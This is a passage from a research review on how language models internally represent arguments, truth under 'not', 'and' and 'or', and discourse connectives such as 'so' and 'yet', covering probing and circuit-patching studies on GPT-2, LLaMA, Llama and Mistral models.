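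The information about which statements matter levelled off by layer 2, while the height scores kept rising until the middle layers. This is consistent with LLaMA first selecting the relevant statements and then working out their heights in the tree. In random samples of 64 to 128 questions, accuracy correlated with the height score (0.71) and more weakly with the selection score (0.27). These correlations do not establish whether LLaMA uses the tree or whether easy questions just have clearer attention patterns.

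The only causal test used GPT-2 on a different task, finding the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. Fine-tuning raised the selection score from 0.26 or less to between 0.77 and 0.94. Removing the 10% of heads that focused most on numbers of a particular size greatly reduced accuracy, while removing 40% of the heads that focused on particular positions had little effect. This is decent evidence that GPT-2 uses attention to size in this task, but the task is quite different from following an argument.

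*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) describes a clearer mechanism in a transformer trained to find paths through trees. The model climbs one level of the tree per layer, with the help of "deduction heads".

### Premises and claims in natural arguments

Few if any published studies from 2025 and 2026 probe activations for premise, claim, support or attack in arguments written by people. Recent work on these roles instead prompts models to label them. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) compares models' judgements of support, attack and neutrality with human annotations, and finds that GPT models do better than Llama and DeepSeek models. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) has models state a passage's claim, the basis for it, and the kind of move that connects the two. Good answers show that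 a model can label an argument on request, but not that it encodes the roles when it reads or writes one.

The labels used to train a probe may rest on surface cues. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) compares two ways of using a language model to label support and attack in debates. With ordinary prompting, the model often relied on individual words, and 17.8% of the attacks it found were between arguments by the same person. When the method also used the probabilities the model gave each label, that figure fell to 7.2%. A probe trained on debates labeled this way could easily pick up the same cues.

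A better test would keep a sentence fixed and change its role:

- Bob skipped lunch, so he is hungry.
- We should feed Bob, since he is hungry.

"He is hungry" is the conclusion in "Bob skipped lunch, so he is hungry" and the premise in "We should feed Bob, since he is hungry". A probe on the activations at "hungry" could distinguish the two roles by detecting "so" and "since". If it still worked on "Bob skipped lunch. He is hungry" and "We should feed Bob. He is hungry", it would have to rely on something else. The test would also need many different topics, so that words such as "should" didn't predict the role.

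### Latent Debate

Chen, Yin and Toni (2025), in *Latent Debate*, describe activations themselves as arguments. Their method predicts whether a model will call a claim true or false:

1. Give the model a claim followed by a request to judge it, and save the activations at the last five or six tokens in every layer except the last.
2. Apply the logit lens to each activation and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False". This gives a strength τ between −1 (false) and 1 (true), which is then scaled by the importance of the token.
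3. Link the activations from left to right within each layer, and link the rightmost ones from lower layers to higher ones. A link counts as support if the two strengths have the same sign, and as an attack if they differ.
4. Update the strengths along the links. The sign of the last one is the predicted answer.

If E is the sum of the strengths that feed into an activation, its updated strength is:

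σ = tanh(E) + τ · (1 − tanh|E|)

An activation with strength −0.5 that receives an attack of 0.1 ends up at −0.35. Chen and colleagues say they use "argument" metaphorically. An activation in this scheme leans towards true or false but need not contain a premise or a conclusion.

The resulting "debate" is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a more complex one. This is how often it matched the language model's own answer, averaged over six datasets:

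| Method | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all the activations | 80.0% | 90.8% | 90.0% |
| Latent Debate | 83.6% | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| Last token, highest layer used | 87.0% | 97.2% | 95.4% |

A single late activation outperforms the debate in two of the three models. Chen and colleagues reply that one activation doesn't capture the model's internal structure, but they acknowledge that their method is not significantly more accurate than simpler ones. They chose by hand which activations to link, and linking more of them made the predictions worse. With the densest network, agreement for Llama-8B fell from 84.3% to 47.8%.

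Predicting a model's decision is weaker evidence that it represents an argument than finding that argument in its activations, because many different summaries of a process can predict its result. Someone who polls a jury just before the vote can predict the verdict without learning which evidence persuaded anyone. Similarly, late activations already contain much of the answer, so combining them will usually reproduce it. To show that a model represents an argument, researchers would have to find activations that track which claims support which, then change them and see the conclusion change accordingly, an intervention that Latent Debate does not include.

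The method may be more useful for spotting mistakes. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as how much the activations disagree, and it distinguished false answers from true ones with an average AUROC of 0.82, the same as a standard probe on the last layer. When they trained both on one dataset and tested them on five others, their classifier did better than the probe (0.75 against 0.69). Disagreement in the middle layers was the most informative feature.

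## Reading the truth of negated and compound statements

"Not", "and" and "or" have exact truth tables, so researchers can test how a model encodes them without hiring annotators. They train a probe to separate true statements from false ones, then add a connective to the statements and check whether the probe's score changes as the truth table requires.

### The truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models with simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They first used activation patching to find where a model stores a statement's truth. Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes "The city of Chicago is in Canada" true, and activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, turned out to affect whether the model then answered TRUE or FALSE. They averaged these activations over true statements and over false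 ones, and took the difference:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

The vector θ is a *truth direction*. The score of a new statement with activation x is θ · x, and true statements should score higher than false ones.

θ might measure how probable a sentence is rather than whether it is true. Truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text have a correlation of 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. The second correlation is negative because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. To test whether probability explains the results, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to separate likely from unlikely text that stated no facts. Those probes did worse than chance on datasets where true sentences tend to be improbable, so the models encode something about truth beyond probability.

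Marks and Tegmark also took θ from plain and negated city statements and added it to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements about Spanish translations. This closed 85% of the gap between the model's answers to false and true statements, and subtracting θ from true statements closed 97%. A direction from logistic regression closed only 33% and 52%, although it classified the statements about equally well. But the direction for likely text closed 70% and 54%, which weakens the case that θ works because it encodes truth. The translation statements contained no connectives, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses θ when it processes "not".

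### Why probes fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested an earlier type of truth probe on LLaMA-30B. The probes were small networks trained on statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

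| Layer (of 60) | Plain scientific facts | Negated facts, trained on plain statements | Negated facts, trained also on negated company statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

The probes were 37% accurate on negated statements, below the 50% expected from random guessing. They tended to label these statements as if "not" were missing.

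Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search (Burns et al., 2022), which trains a probe without truth labels. The probe is trained to give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to 1, with one near 0 and the other near 1. A probe can do this by detecting the word "not", and the probes usually did. At the last layer, the probe gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and its accuracy at telling true statements from false ones was 55%.

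Their wider objection is that many properties coincide with truth on any dataset that people can label, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". Testing probes on negated statements can't rule out all of these. If people commonly believe that the earth orbits the sun, they also commonly reject the negated version, so a probe for common belief would pass the test. This matters less for the study of connectives, because a model must take account of "not" to track either property, but it matters a great deal for lie detection. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

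### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024 that the failure on "not" comes from a second direction. One direction, t_G, separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other, t_P, separates plain statements correctly but reverses negated ones, so in effect it tracks whether a statement would be true without "not". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) describe this proposal in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* and test it at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

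For statements about cities, let *match* be +1 if the city is in the named country and −1 if it isn't, and let *truth* be +1 or −1 for the whole statement. Ignoring everything unrelated to truth, the account is:

x ≈ truth · t_G + match · t_P

In plain statements, truth and match are equal, so a probe trained only on these learns θ = 2(t_G + t_P). In negated statements they have opposite signs, so the true ones lie at t_G − t_P and the false ones at −t_G + t_P. The gap between the average scores of true and false negated statements is then:

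θ · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_P is longer than t_G, the gap is negative and the probe gets negated statements backwards. If the two are equally long, the probe performs at chance. If t_G is longer, the probe succeeds.

Poulis and colleagues found all three stages in a single model. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, compared with about 10% for t_G. At layer 12, which Bürger's group had analysed, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and the probe worked on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for plain statements was opposite to the one for negated statements. The two directions were later at right angles, and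 finally aligned.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of processing rather than a fixed property of truth directions. Early layers seem to represent whether Paris and France go together, and later ones combine that with "not". The direction also depends on the prompt. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before the statement, the directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those found without it. They also transferred poorly to harder tasks. A probe trained to check how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 with five cities, compared with 0.82 for one trained on five.

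### Does a better model help?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that Levinstein and Herrmann blamed the probes for a weakness of the model. Bao's team trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics, including animals, chemical symbols and inventors, and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. They counted an AUROC above 0.5 as success.

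| Model | Topics with successful transfer to "not" |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (base and chat) | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B (base and chat) | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base and instruct) | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The choice of probe made almost no difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. Bao and colleagues left out the probe Bürger's group designed around two directions, partly because they expected it to offer no advantage on capable models.

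A probe passes on a topic if its AUROC is above 0.5. If each of the six AUROCs were equally likely to fall above or below 0.5, at least four would pass about a third of the time. Zero passes and six passes would each occur only once in 64 trials, so those results are more informative than the ones in between. The probes on Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics, which suggests that they systematically did not account for "not".

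Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, chosen because it best separated true and false statements overall. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced in the instruct version. A later layer might have given a better result, so the table may partly reflect how early each model incorporates "not". Layer choice is less likely to explain the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found, because the three layers they probed (52, 56 and 60) are all near the end of LLaMA-30B. Bao's group suggests that this older model handled "not" less consistently, which would explain those failures.

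They also repeated the basic probing with random weights in place of Llama-3.1-8B's trained ones. AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The truth direction therefore comes from training, though this control did not involve connectives.

### "And" and "or": a test that ignores the connective

Bao and colleagues next trained probes on single statements, plain and negated, and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". On Llama-3.1-8B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on both kinds of pair. Scores were higher for "and" than for "or" on three topics: animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" may be harder for the model to interpret.

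But a probe can pass this test without any information about the connective. Suppose its score is simply the number of true parts:

| A | B | Score | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | 2 | T | T |
| T | F | 1 | F | T |
| F | T | 1 | F | T |
| F | F | 0 | F | F |

Among the "and" statements, the only true one scores 2 and the false ones score 1, 1 and 0. The true statement outscores every false one, so AUROC is 1.0. Among the "or" statements, the true ones score 2, 1 and 1 and the false one scores 0, so AUROC is again 1.0. Both connectives are scored the same way, but AUROC only compares statements within a test set, so the line between true and false can fall between 1 and 2 for "and" and between 0 and 1 for "or".

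Among statements with exactly one true part, those joined by "or" are true and those joined by "and" are false, but all of them score 1. AUROC counts ties as half, so it falls to 0.5 when the two connectives are pooled.

The next table gives the same calculation for other simple scores. These are worked examples and not measurements from a model.

| What the score reflects | "and" alone | "or" alone | All eight pooled | One true part, pooled |
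|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of true parts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Truth of the second part only | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Whether both parts are true | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Presence of the word "or" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Truth of the whole statement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first three scores would all exceed an AUROC of 0.5 on both "and" and "or" statements. A score that treats every pair as if it were joined by "and" would even do better on "and" than on "or", the same pattern Bao and colleagues found on three topics. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements transferred well to "and", but a probe that only counted the true parts would also transfer well. Negation is a stricter test because a probe that ignores "not" gets an AUROC of 0 on negated statements.

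The pooled test on statements with one true part catches the first three shortcuts, but a probe that only detects "or" gets a perfect score on it. A probe that counts the true parts and adds 1 if the statement contains "or" would also get 1.0 in every column, because true statements would score 2 or 3 and false ones 0 or 1.

A stronger test would train the probe on single statements only, join the same two parts with each connective, and measure the difference:

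D(A, B) = score("A or B") − score("A and B")

If the activations reflect the connective's effect on truth, D should be close to zero when both parts are true or both are false, and clearly positive when exactly one is true. A fixed increase for the word "or" would raise D equally in all four cases.

Researchers should be able to do part of this with the published data. Marks and Tegmark released 1,500 "and" statements and 1,500 "or" statements about cities. Bao and colleagues used similar sets for all six topics and rewrote the "or" statements to repeat the subject in full, as the "and" statements did. The parts of each compound have known labels, so researchers should be able to pick out the compounds with one true part and pool them. To calculate D, they would also need each pair of parts joined by both "and" and "or", and they could generate these compounds from the existing parts. Bao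 and colleagues report "and" and "or" only separately, and Poulis and colleagues did not test "or". Their results show that the truth of the parts carries over into compound statements, but not that the model has applied the connective.

### Can a model learn the difference from text?

There is some reason to doubt that "and" and "or" are easy to tell apart. Both join two statements and can appear in the same places in a sentence. Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021), in *AND does not mean OR*, tested whether text alone reveals the difference. They trained small networks on four artificial collections of logical formulas, each with 100,000 sentences:

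- any grammatical formula;
- only formulas that could be true, which leaves out "A and not A";
- short formulas that distinguish some possible situations from others;
- formulas that could be true, each followed by a list saying which of its symbols are true and which are false.

Each connective had five interchangeable symbols. If a network had learned the symbols' meanings, its vectors for the five "and" symbols should have been more similar to each other than to its vectors for the "or" symbols. A probe classified each symbol by its most similar example.

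Almost every network separated "not" from the other connectives, which is unsurprising because "not" applies to one statement and the others join two. Only one network, a small transformer trained with explicit truth values, fully separated "and" from "or". The grammar of the first collection treats "and" and "or" identically, so networks had no way to learn the difference from it. The second collection has only indirect clues, such as containing "A or not A" but never "A and not A".

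The networks had at most 545,000 parameters, and Traylor and colleagues examined only the vectors for individual symbols, before any layer had processed them in context. Larger models might distinguish the connectives in later layers. Ordinary text also gives more clues than these formulas, and other kinds of training data may help. In *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language* (2023), models trained to answer questions about images did better than chance on both "and" and "or". They favoured the inclusive reading of "or" at first, and the exclusive reading emerged later in training.

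An older experiment found the same contrast between "not" and the other two connectives, "and" and "or", without using language data. In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) trained a small recurrent network, an earlier type of language-processing network, on a game in which one half of the network describes a set of objects to the other half using a vector of 64 numbers. A single matrix turned the vector for a description such as "red objects" into one that the second half treated as "objects that are not red". The transformed vectors gave the right decision for 97% of objects. For "or" and "and", they transformed two vectors and added the results, which gave 92% and 90%. The result for "and" is less impressive than it looks, because simply accepting objects that exactly matched the original targets already gave 81%.

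### Do models represent every exclusive "or"?

Handling "not" correctly requires an exclusive "or". A statement about a city's country is true if the city and country match or the sentence contains "not", but not both. No weighted sum of those two features can separate true statements from false ones, because the four combinations form a square with the true ones at opposite corners, and a straight line can put at most three of the four on the correct side. The activations must therefore contain a further direction, t_G.

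The LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* raises the possibility that models compute the exclusive "or" (XOR) of almost any two features, useful or not. Its author put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of plain and negated city statements and ran them through LLaMA-2-13B. A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a text either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. It's hard to see what use the model would have for this combination. After the author shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but they did no better on the combination than the 75% that an ordinary "or" achieves.

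Readers of the post proposed two explanations. Features may interfere with each other, so that the activation for "not" differs slightly depending on whether "Alice" is present, and a probe can pick up the difference. Or models may benefit from computing many combinations in early layers in case they are useful in later ones. It is unclear how general the effect is. One reader tried a similar experiment with product reviews on another model, and reported with low confidence that accuracy on the combination never exceeded 75%. Another found that accuracy for Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only in the last layer, at one point in training. The original dataset was also small enough for the split between training and test statements to distort some scores, so the author repeated the experiment with 10,000 new inputs.

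If models do represent arbitrary combinations, a successful probe for a combination, such as truth under negation (match combined with "not"), is weak evidence that the model computed it for a purpose. The strength of the direction helps to distinguish a combination computed for a purpose from a by-product. A truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, so any direction that combined truth with the speaker's name must have been weak. By the equation above, a probe trained on plain statements can succeed on negated ones only if t_G is stronger than t_P. In the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_G is stronger, which is hard to explain as a by-product of two unrelated features.

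## Interventions on discourse connectives such as "so" and "but"

Two studies changed activations to test how models use discourse connectives. Miao and Kan studied 13 PDTB relations in GPT-2 medium. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, compared "so" with "yet" in a Llama and a Mistral model. Both teams could change a model's answer by patching a small part of the model. But both studies had models choose between two answers, so some of the parts the teams found may help pick an answer rather than represent a relation.

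### The completion task

Miao and Kan call their task Completion under Discourse Relation. Like the canteen prompts described earlier, each prompt contains two endings, an instruction to choose one, the first span, and a connective, in that order. The two versions of an item differ only in the connective.

Miao and Kan built the items from texts that annotators had already labelled. In one, "however" links Robert S. Ehrlich's resignation as chairman to the statement that he will stay as a director and consultant. Miao and Kan replaced "however" with "so" and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write a matching ending, "the company faced significant leadership challenges afterward". Each relation has five such replacement connectives.

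| Corpus | Labels | Relations | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* articles | PDTB | 13 | 11,843 |
| GUM (mixed genres) | PDTB-style | 12 | 5,253 |
| GUM (mixed genres) | RST | 17 | 6,805 |
| Chat between players of the board game Catan | SDRT | 10 | 3,853 |
| Total | | | 27,754 |

GPT-2 medium needed two rounds of fine-tuning. The first trained it to pick a real continuation over a mismatched one, and the second trained it on the completion task, using half of the PDTB items.

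| Fine-tuning | Accuracy, original connective | Accuracy, swapped connective |
|---|---|---|
| First round only | 46% | 58% |
| Both rounds | 80% | 80% |

After the first round, the model chose GPT-4o-mini's ending 58% of the time when the connective called for it and 54% of the time when it didn't, a difference of only four percentage points. Most of the skill that Miao and Kan later traced therefore appeared in the second round, and the circuits may not describe how the original GPT-2 handles "so" in ordinary text.

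### Finding the circuit

Miao and Kan looked for important *edges*. An edge carries the output of one component, u, to a later component, v. They estimated the effect of patching each edge with attribution patching:

g(u → v) ≈ (z_u,original − z_u,swapped) · ∇_v L(swapped)

Here z_u is the output of u in the run with the original or the swapped connective. L is the logit difference between the original ending and GPT-4o-mini's, and ∇_v L is its gradient at v. An edge scores high if swapping the connective changes u's output and that change can affect the answer through v. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover every edge, which made the search about a thousand times faster than patching each edge individually.

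For each relation, they averaged g over 32 items and ranked the edges by the absolute value of that average. They then ran the model on the swapped connective while restoring the top edges to their values from the original run. Restoring about 200 edges, or 0.2% of the model's connections, brought the score to roughly 90% of the full model's. Randomly chosen edges had almost no effect until more than 1,000 were restored. GPT-2 large gave similar results with fewer edges.

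Their score is the patched logit difference divided by the clean one. Unlike the recovery formula given earlier, it doesn't subtract the corrupted run, so it starts far below zero, where the model still prefers the other ending. The fine-tuned model's average logit differences (7.07 for the original connective and −6.59 for the swapped one) allow a rough conversion:

| Edges restored | Miao and Kan's score | Logit difference | Recovery |
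|---|---|---|---|
| None | −93% | −6.6 | 0% |
| Name-prediction circuit | 50% | 3.5 | 74% |
| About 200 discourse edges | 90% | 6.4 | 95% |
| All | 100% | 7.1 | 100% |

As a baseline, Miao and Kan rebuilt the name-prediction circuit, which completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and tested it on the completion task. Its score levelled off at about 50%, which they take as a sign that discourse requires its own skills. The baseline looks stronger after the conversion, because at 50% the average preference has already switched to the right ending. It did as well as the discourse circuits or better on two relations, Conjunction ("and") and Equivalence ("in other words"). The discourse circuits had a larger lead on the comparison relations and on Reason and Result, so the case for special discourse machinery is stronger for "because", "so" and "however" than for "and".

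Miao and Kan also merged the 13 circuits into broader ones, following the PDTB's hierarchy of labels. The circuits for the four broadest classes, such as Comparison, performed as well as the specific ones once they had about 300 edges. For Reason and Result, the merged Contingency circuit did as well as the specific ones or better. The model was weaker on these two relations, and Miao and Kan suspect that the specific circuits for them overfitted. A single 137-edge circuit for all the relations did worse.

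### Transfer to other annotation schemes

Miao and Kan tested whether the circuits depend on one annotation scheme by applying each PDTB circuit to the matching relation in the other corpora. For example, they applied the PDTB circuit for Reason to SDRT's Explanation. With about 200 edges, the PDTB circuits nearly matched circuits found directly on those corpora.

The PDTB circuit transferred less well to the Catan chat at first, scoring only 50% after 100 edges. Miao and Kan looked at items where the first 30 edges of the PDTB circuit failed but the first 30 edges of the chat data's own circuit succeeded. One item joins "yay!!!!!" to "I don't care who wins now" with "because". In another, the second span, "think clay is in abundance this game", has no subject. Sentences like these are rare in business journalism. The edges missing from the PDTB circuit included one from the input to the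 first MLP block, which they think helps the model process the connective.

The transfer is evidence that the circuits are not specific to financial news. It is weaker evidence that the model has a general representation of each relation, because the prompt format and the source of the swapped endings were the same for every corpus. A circuit for matching listed endings to connectives would also transfer.

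### Shared features and discourse-only edges

Miao and Kan compared the discourse circuits with circuits for five linguistic features: antonyms, synonyms, negation, modal verbs such as "should", and coreference (linking "Lisa" to "she"). They used short prompts to identify the feature circuits, such as "The sky was bright, far from", where the expected next word is "dark". The modal verb circuit overlapped most with the discourse circuits, and the coreference circuit overlapped least. Coreference mattered most in Expansion relations, where the second span often says more about the same person or thing.

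In the lower layers, every edge in the discourse circuits also belonged to a feature circuit. Edges found only in the discourse circuits ran mostly from layers 8–16 to layers 10–20 of the 24-layer model. Miao and Kan conclude that lower layers handle general linguistic features and higher layers represent discourse.

The comparison is incomplete because the feature prompts don't list two endings, so they don't require the model to compare endings or copy the chosen one. A discourse-only edge could therefore represent a relation, but it could also contribute to either of those tasks.

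### Selecting an option or representing a relation

The circuits for different relations overlap heavily, with any two sharing 80 to 120 of their top 200 edges. Two random sets of that size would share fewer than one on average, and the name-prediction circuit shares only about 20 edges with the discourse circuits. So the shared edges include more than general machinery for predicting words. All the discourse prompts require the model to read a connective, compare two endings and start writing one of them, and the shared edges could do any of these things.

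Miao and Kan applied each of the 13 circuits to the other 12 relations and found no correlation between a circuit's score on a relation and its overlap with that relation's own circuit (r = −0.007). A positive correlation might be expected if the remaining edges encoded particular relations. They note that the overlaps fall in a narrow range, which makes a correlation hard to detect. They did find a correlation when applying circuits across corpora, with r = 0.44 from the PDTB to the PDTB-style labels on GUM.

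Overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether they do the same job, because a circuit can share most of its edges with another and still be disabled by a few missing connections. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes a circuit for the name-prediction task that contained at least 90% of the components researchers had identified by hand but recovered 0% of the model's performance.

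Circuits for largely unrelated tasks also often share parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks, including addition and name prediction, in five models. In circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit hurt accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own. With the attribution method closest to Miao and Kan's, the difference averaged 0.7 percentage points. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more task-specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but they changed so much between examples that they hardly described the task as a whole.

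Edges are more selective than whole components, but *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that smaller models reuse more of their top 200 edges across tasks, perhaps because they have fewer alternative routes. GPT-2 medium is small, so its size may explain some of the overlap between relations.

Other evidence suggests that edge circuits reflect the skill a task requires. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) studied five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Circuits for arithmetic were similar whether the problem was written in digits or words, but the circuit changed when the prompt asked the model to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" instead of calculating it. If GPT-2 medium behaves the same way, the shared discourse edges probably reflect more than the wording of the prompt. They might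 still implement one skill, choosing the ending that suits a connective, without representing each relation separately.

The endings may also reveal the correct answer. Miao and Kan told GPT-4o-mini to make each relation as obvious as possible and to try negation or another contrast signal for comparison connectives. A model could then score well by choosing an ending with "not" after "however", while largely ignoring the first span. Three connectives ("and", "in short" and "while") are never used as the swapped connective, so the human-written ending is always correct after "and". A model could find it just by recognising GPT-4o-mini's plain style. The fine-tuned model was more than 90% accurate on Conjunction, compared with about 80% on most relations. Miao and Kan attribute this to "and" being an easy default, but the style of the endings could also explain it. They found similar circuit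 scores on 65 endings that Miao wrote by hand, so the circuits are less likely to depend heavily on GPT-4o-mini's style.

The best evidence that the circuits contain something specific to each relation comes from a small experiment without connectives. Miao and Kan took 100 sentence pairs like "Girls like math. Boys like sports", where the relation is unclear, and disrupted the circuits with activations from an unrelated text. Disrupting about 50 edges of the comparison circuits had the full effect on the model's prediction. The Equivalence circuit needed about 100 edges, and disrupting the Conjunction circuit made little difference. Miao and Kan suggest that the model tends to interpret such pairs as contrasts. But the comparison edges might also carry more information of every kind, in which case disrupting them would do more damage however the model interpreted the relation.

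Swapping the order of the two endings would help separate these possibilities, because it would change the position of the correct option while keeping the connective, the relation and the correct words the same. Edges that responded to the swap would be tracking position. Researchers could then remove those edges from the circuit and measure how much of the response to the connective was left.

### "So" against "yet" in Llama and Mistral

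Bhattacharyya and Wein replaced the listed endings with a blank. Given "He slept well last night, yet he was ____ to run this morning", the model had to choose "able" or "unable". They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each with 32 layers. They used ChatGPT to generate 130 samples for training probes, and they created and checked another 30 for testing.

With only sentences like this one, a model could simply answer "able" after "so" and "unable" after "yet". They therefore added sentences in which the first clause describes something bad, and negated versions of both kinds:

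| First clause | After "so" | After "yet" |
|---|---|---|
| John studied hard | able | unable |
| She breaks rules | unable | able |
| She did not break rules | able | unable |

This is an exclusive "or", so the model must combine the connective with the first clause. Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama's F1 score was 0.96 and Mistral's was 0.80. To find out which words mattered, Bhattacharyya and Wein used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input word contributed to a prediction. They report on their SIGDIAL 2026 poster that the models rely mainly on the connective and on the polarity of the verb, meaning whether it describes something good or bad. The same connective pushed the prediction towards "able" with one kind of verb and towards "unable" with the other.

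They then patched activations between the "so" and "yet" versions of a sentence at two positions. At the connective, only patches in the early-to-middle layers changed the answer. At the last token of the prompt, patches in the lower layers had little effect, but replacing a layer's whole output flipped the answer at around layer 15.

Both patterns follow partly from the design of a transformer. The prompts differ only at the connective and the answer comes from the final token, so patching the connective early enough or the final token late enough must change the answer. The experiment adds the timing by showing that, somewhere in the middle layers, the information leaves the connective and reaches the end of the prompt in a form that determines the answer. Attention outputs mattered at both positions and MLP outputs hardly did, which makes sense if the main step is moving information between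 words.

Some attention layers favoured one answer regardless of the sentence. Layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push towards "unable", while layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly pushed towards "able". A component can therefore have a large effect on the score without responding to the relation.

Probes on Llama's attention heads pointed to similar layers. At the connective, heads in layers 8 to 16 best predicted "able" or "unable", and at the last token most heads after layer 11 did well. Heads around layer 10 also encoded the polarity of the verb and of the whole first clause, which the model must combine with the connective. A few heads in layer 3 predicted the answer almost perfectly at the connective. If the probing data was mainly sentences like "John studied hard", those heads may only distinguish "so" from "yet".

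Finally, Bhattacharyya and Wein used a refined form of attribution patching to find the 1,000 most important edges under different conditions:

| Comparison | Edges in common |
|---|---|
| Prompt with and without worked examples | 51% |
| The same, with negative verbs | 33.9% |
| Positive and negative verbs, no worked examples | 60.8% |
| Positive and negative verbs, with worked examples | 79.4% |

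Adding examples to the prompt changed the circuit more than reversing the verb's polarity did. The 51% also falls within the 40–60% overlap that Miao and Kan found between different relations. The models and methods differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the form of a prompt can affect a circuit as much as the relation in it.

World knowledge may account for some of these models' success, since people who study hard usually pass and people who break rules are often left out. *WUGNECTIVES* removes most of this help by using invented words. A reader can infer that wugs are leafy vegetables from "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" or from "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes". Of 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 13 scored at least five points above chance on causal connectives, but all 17 were at chance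 on concessive ones such as "but", "yet" and "although". Replacing the invented words with real ones raised scores, though least for concessive connectives. A model that fills in "unable" after "yet" may therefore have learned what usually happens to people who study hard and a rule for reversing it, but still fail to draw a new inference from "yet".

### Where the two studies agree on layers

Both studies find that the model processes the discourse relation mainly in its middle layers. In GPT-2 medium, the discourse-only edges start between a third and two thirds of the way up. In Llama, the answer at the last token flips just under halfway up. The performance of Eichin and colleagues' probes, which read relations from attention weights, also levelled off between a quarter and two fifths of the way through a larger model. The two studies agree less about the higher layers. Miao and Kan's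 discourse-only edges continue to about five sixths of the way up, while Bhattacharyya and Wein think the higher layers mostly pass on a result computed earlier.

Middle layers also matter when no discourse relation is involved. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, gave a Llama and a Qwen model multiple-choice questions about colours and school science. Right after the last option, a probe on the middle layers could decode which option the model would choose. The letter it would print could be decoded only in later layers, close to the answer. When they shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, the earlier signal still tracked the chosen option, not its letter. In the completion task, the connective comes after both endings, so the model can't choose until the end of the prompt, but it could go through the same two stages there. The agreement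 on middle layers may therefore reflect how models choose between answers in general.

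## Interventions on "not" and "or"

Language models often answer a question containing "not" as if the word were missing. Interventions show that "not" does change the models' internal computation, but researchers disagree about why the answer so often stays the same. The main causal study of "or" examines how models keep track of the options the word joins.

### A correct shift and a wrong answer

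Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, put 162 questions into four wordings each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts like this one:

- An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a
- An animal that is not an amphibian is a

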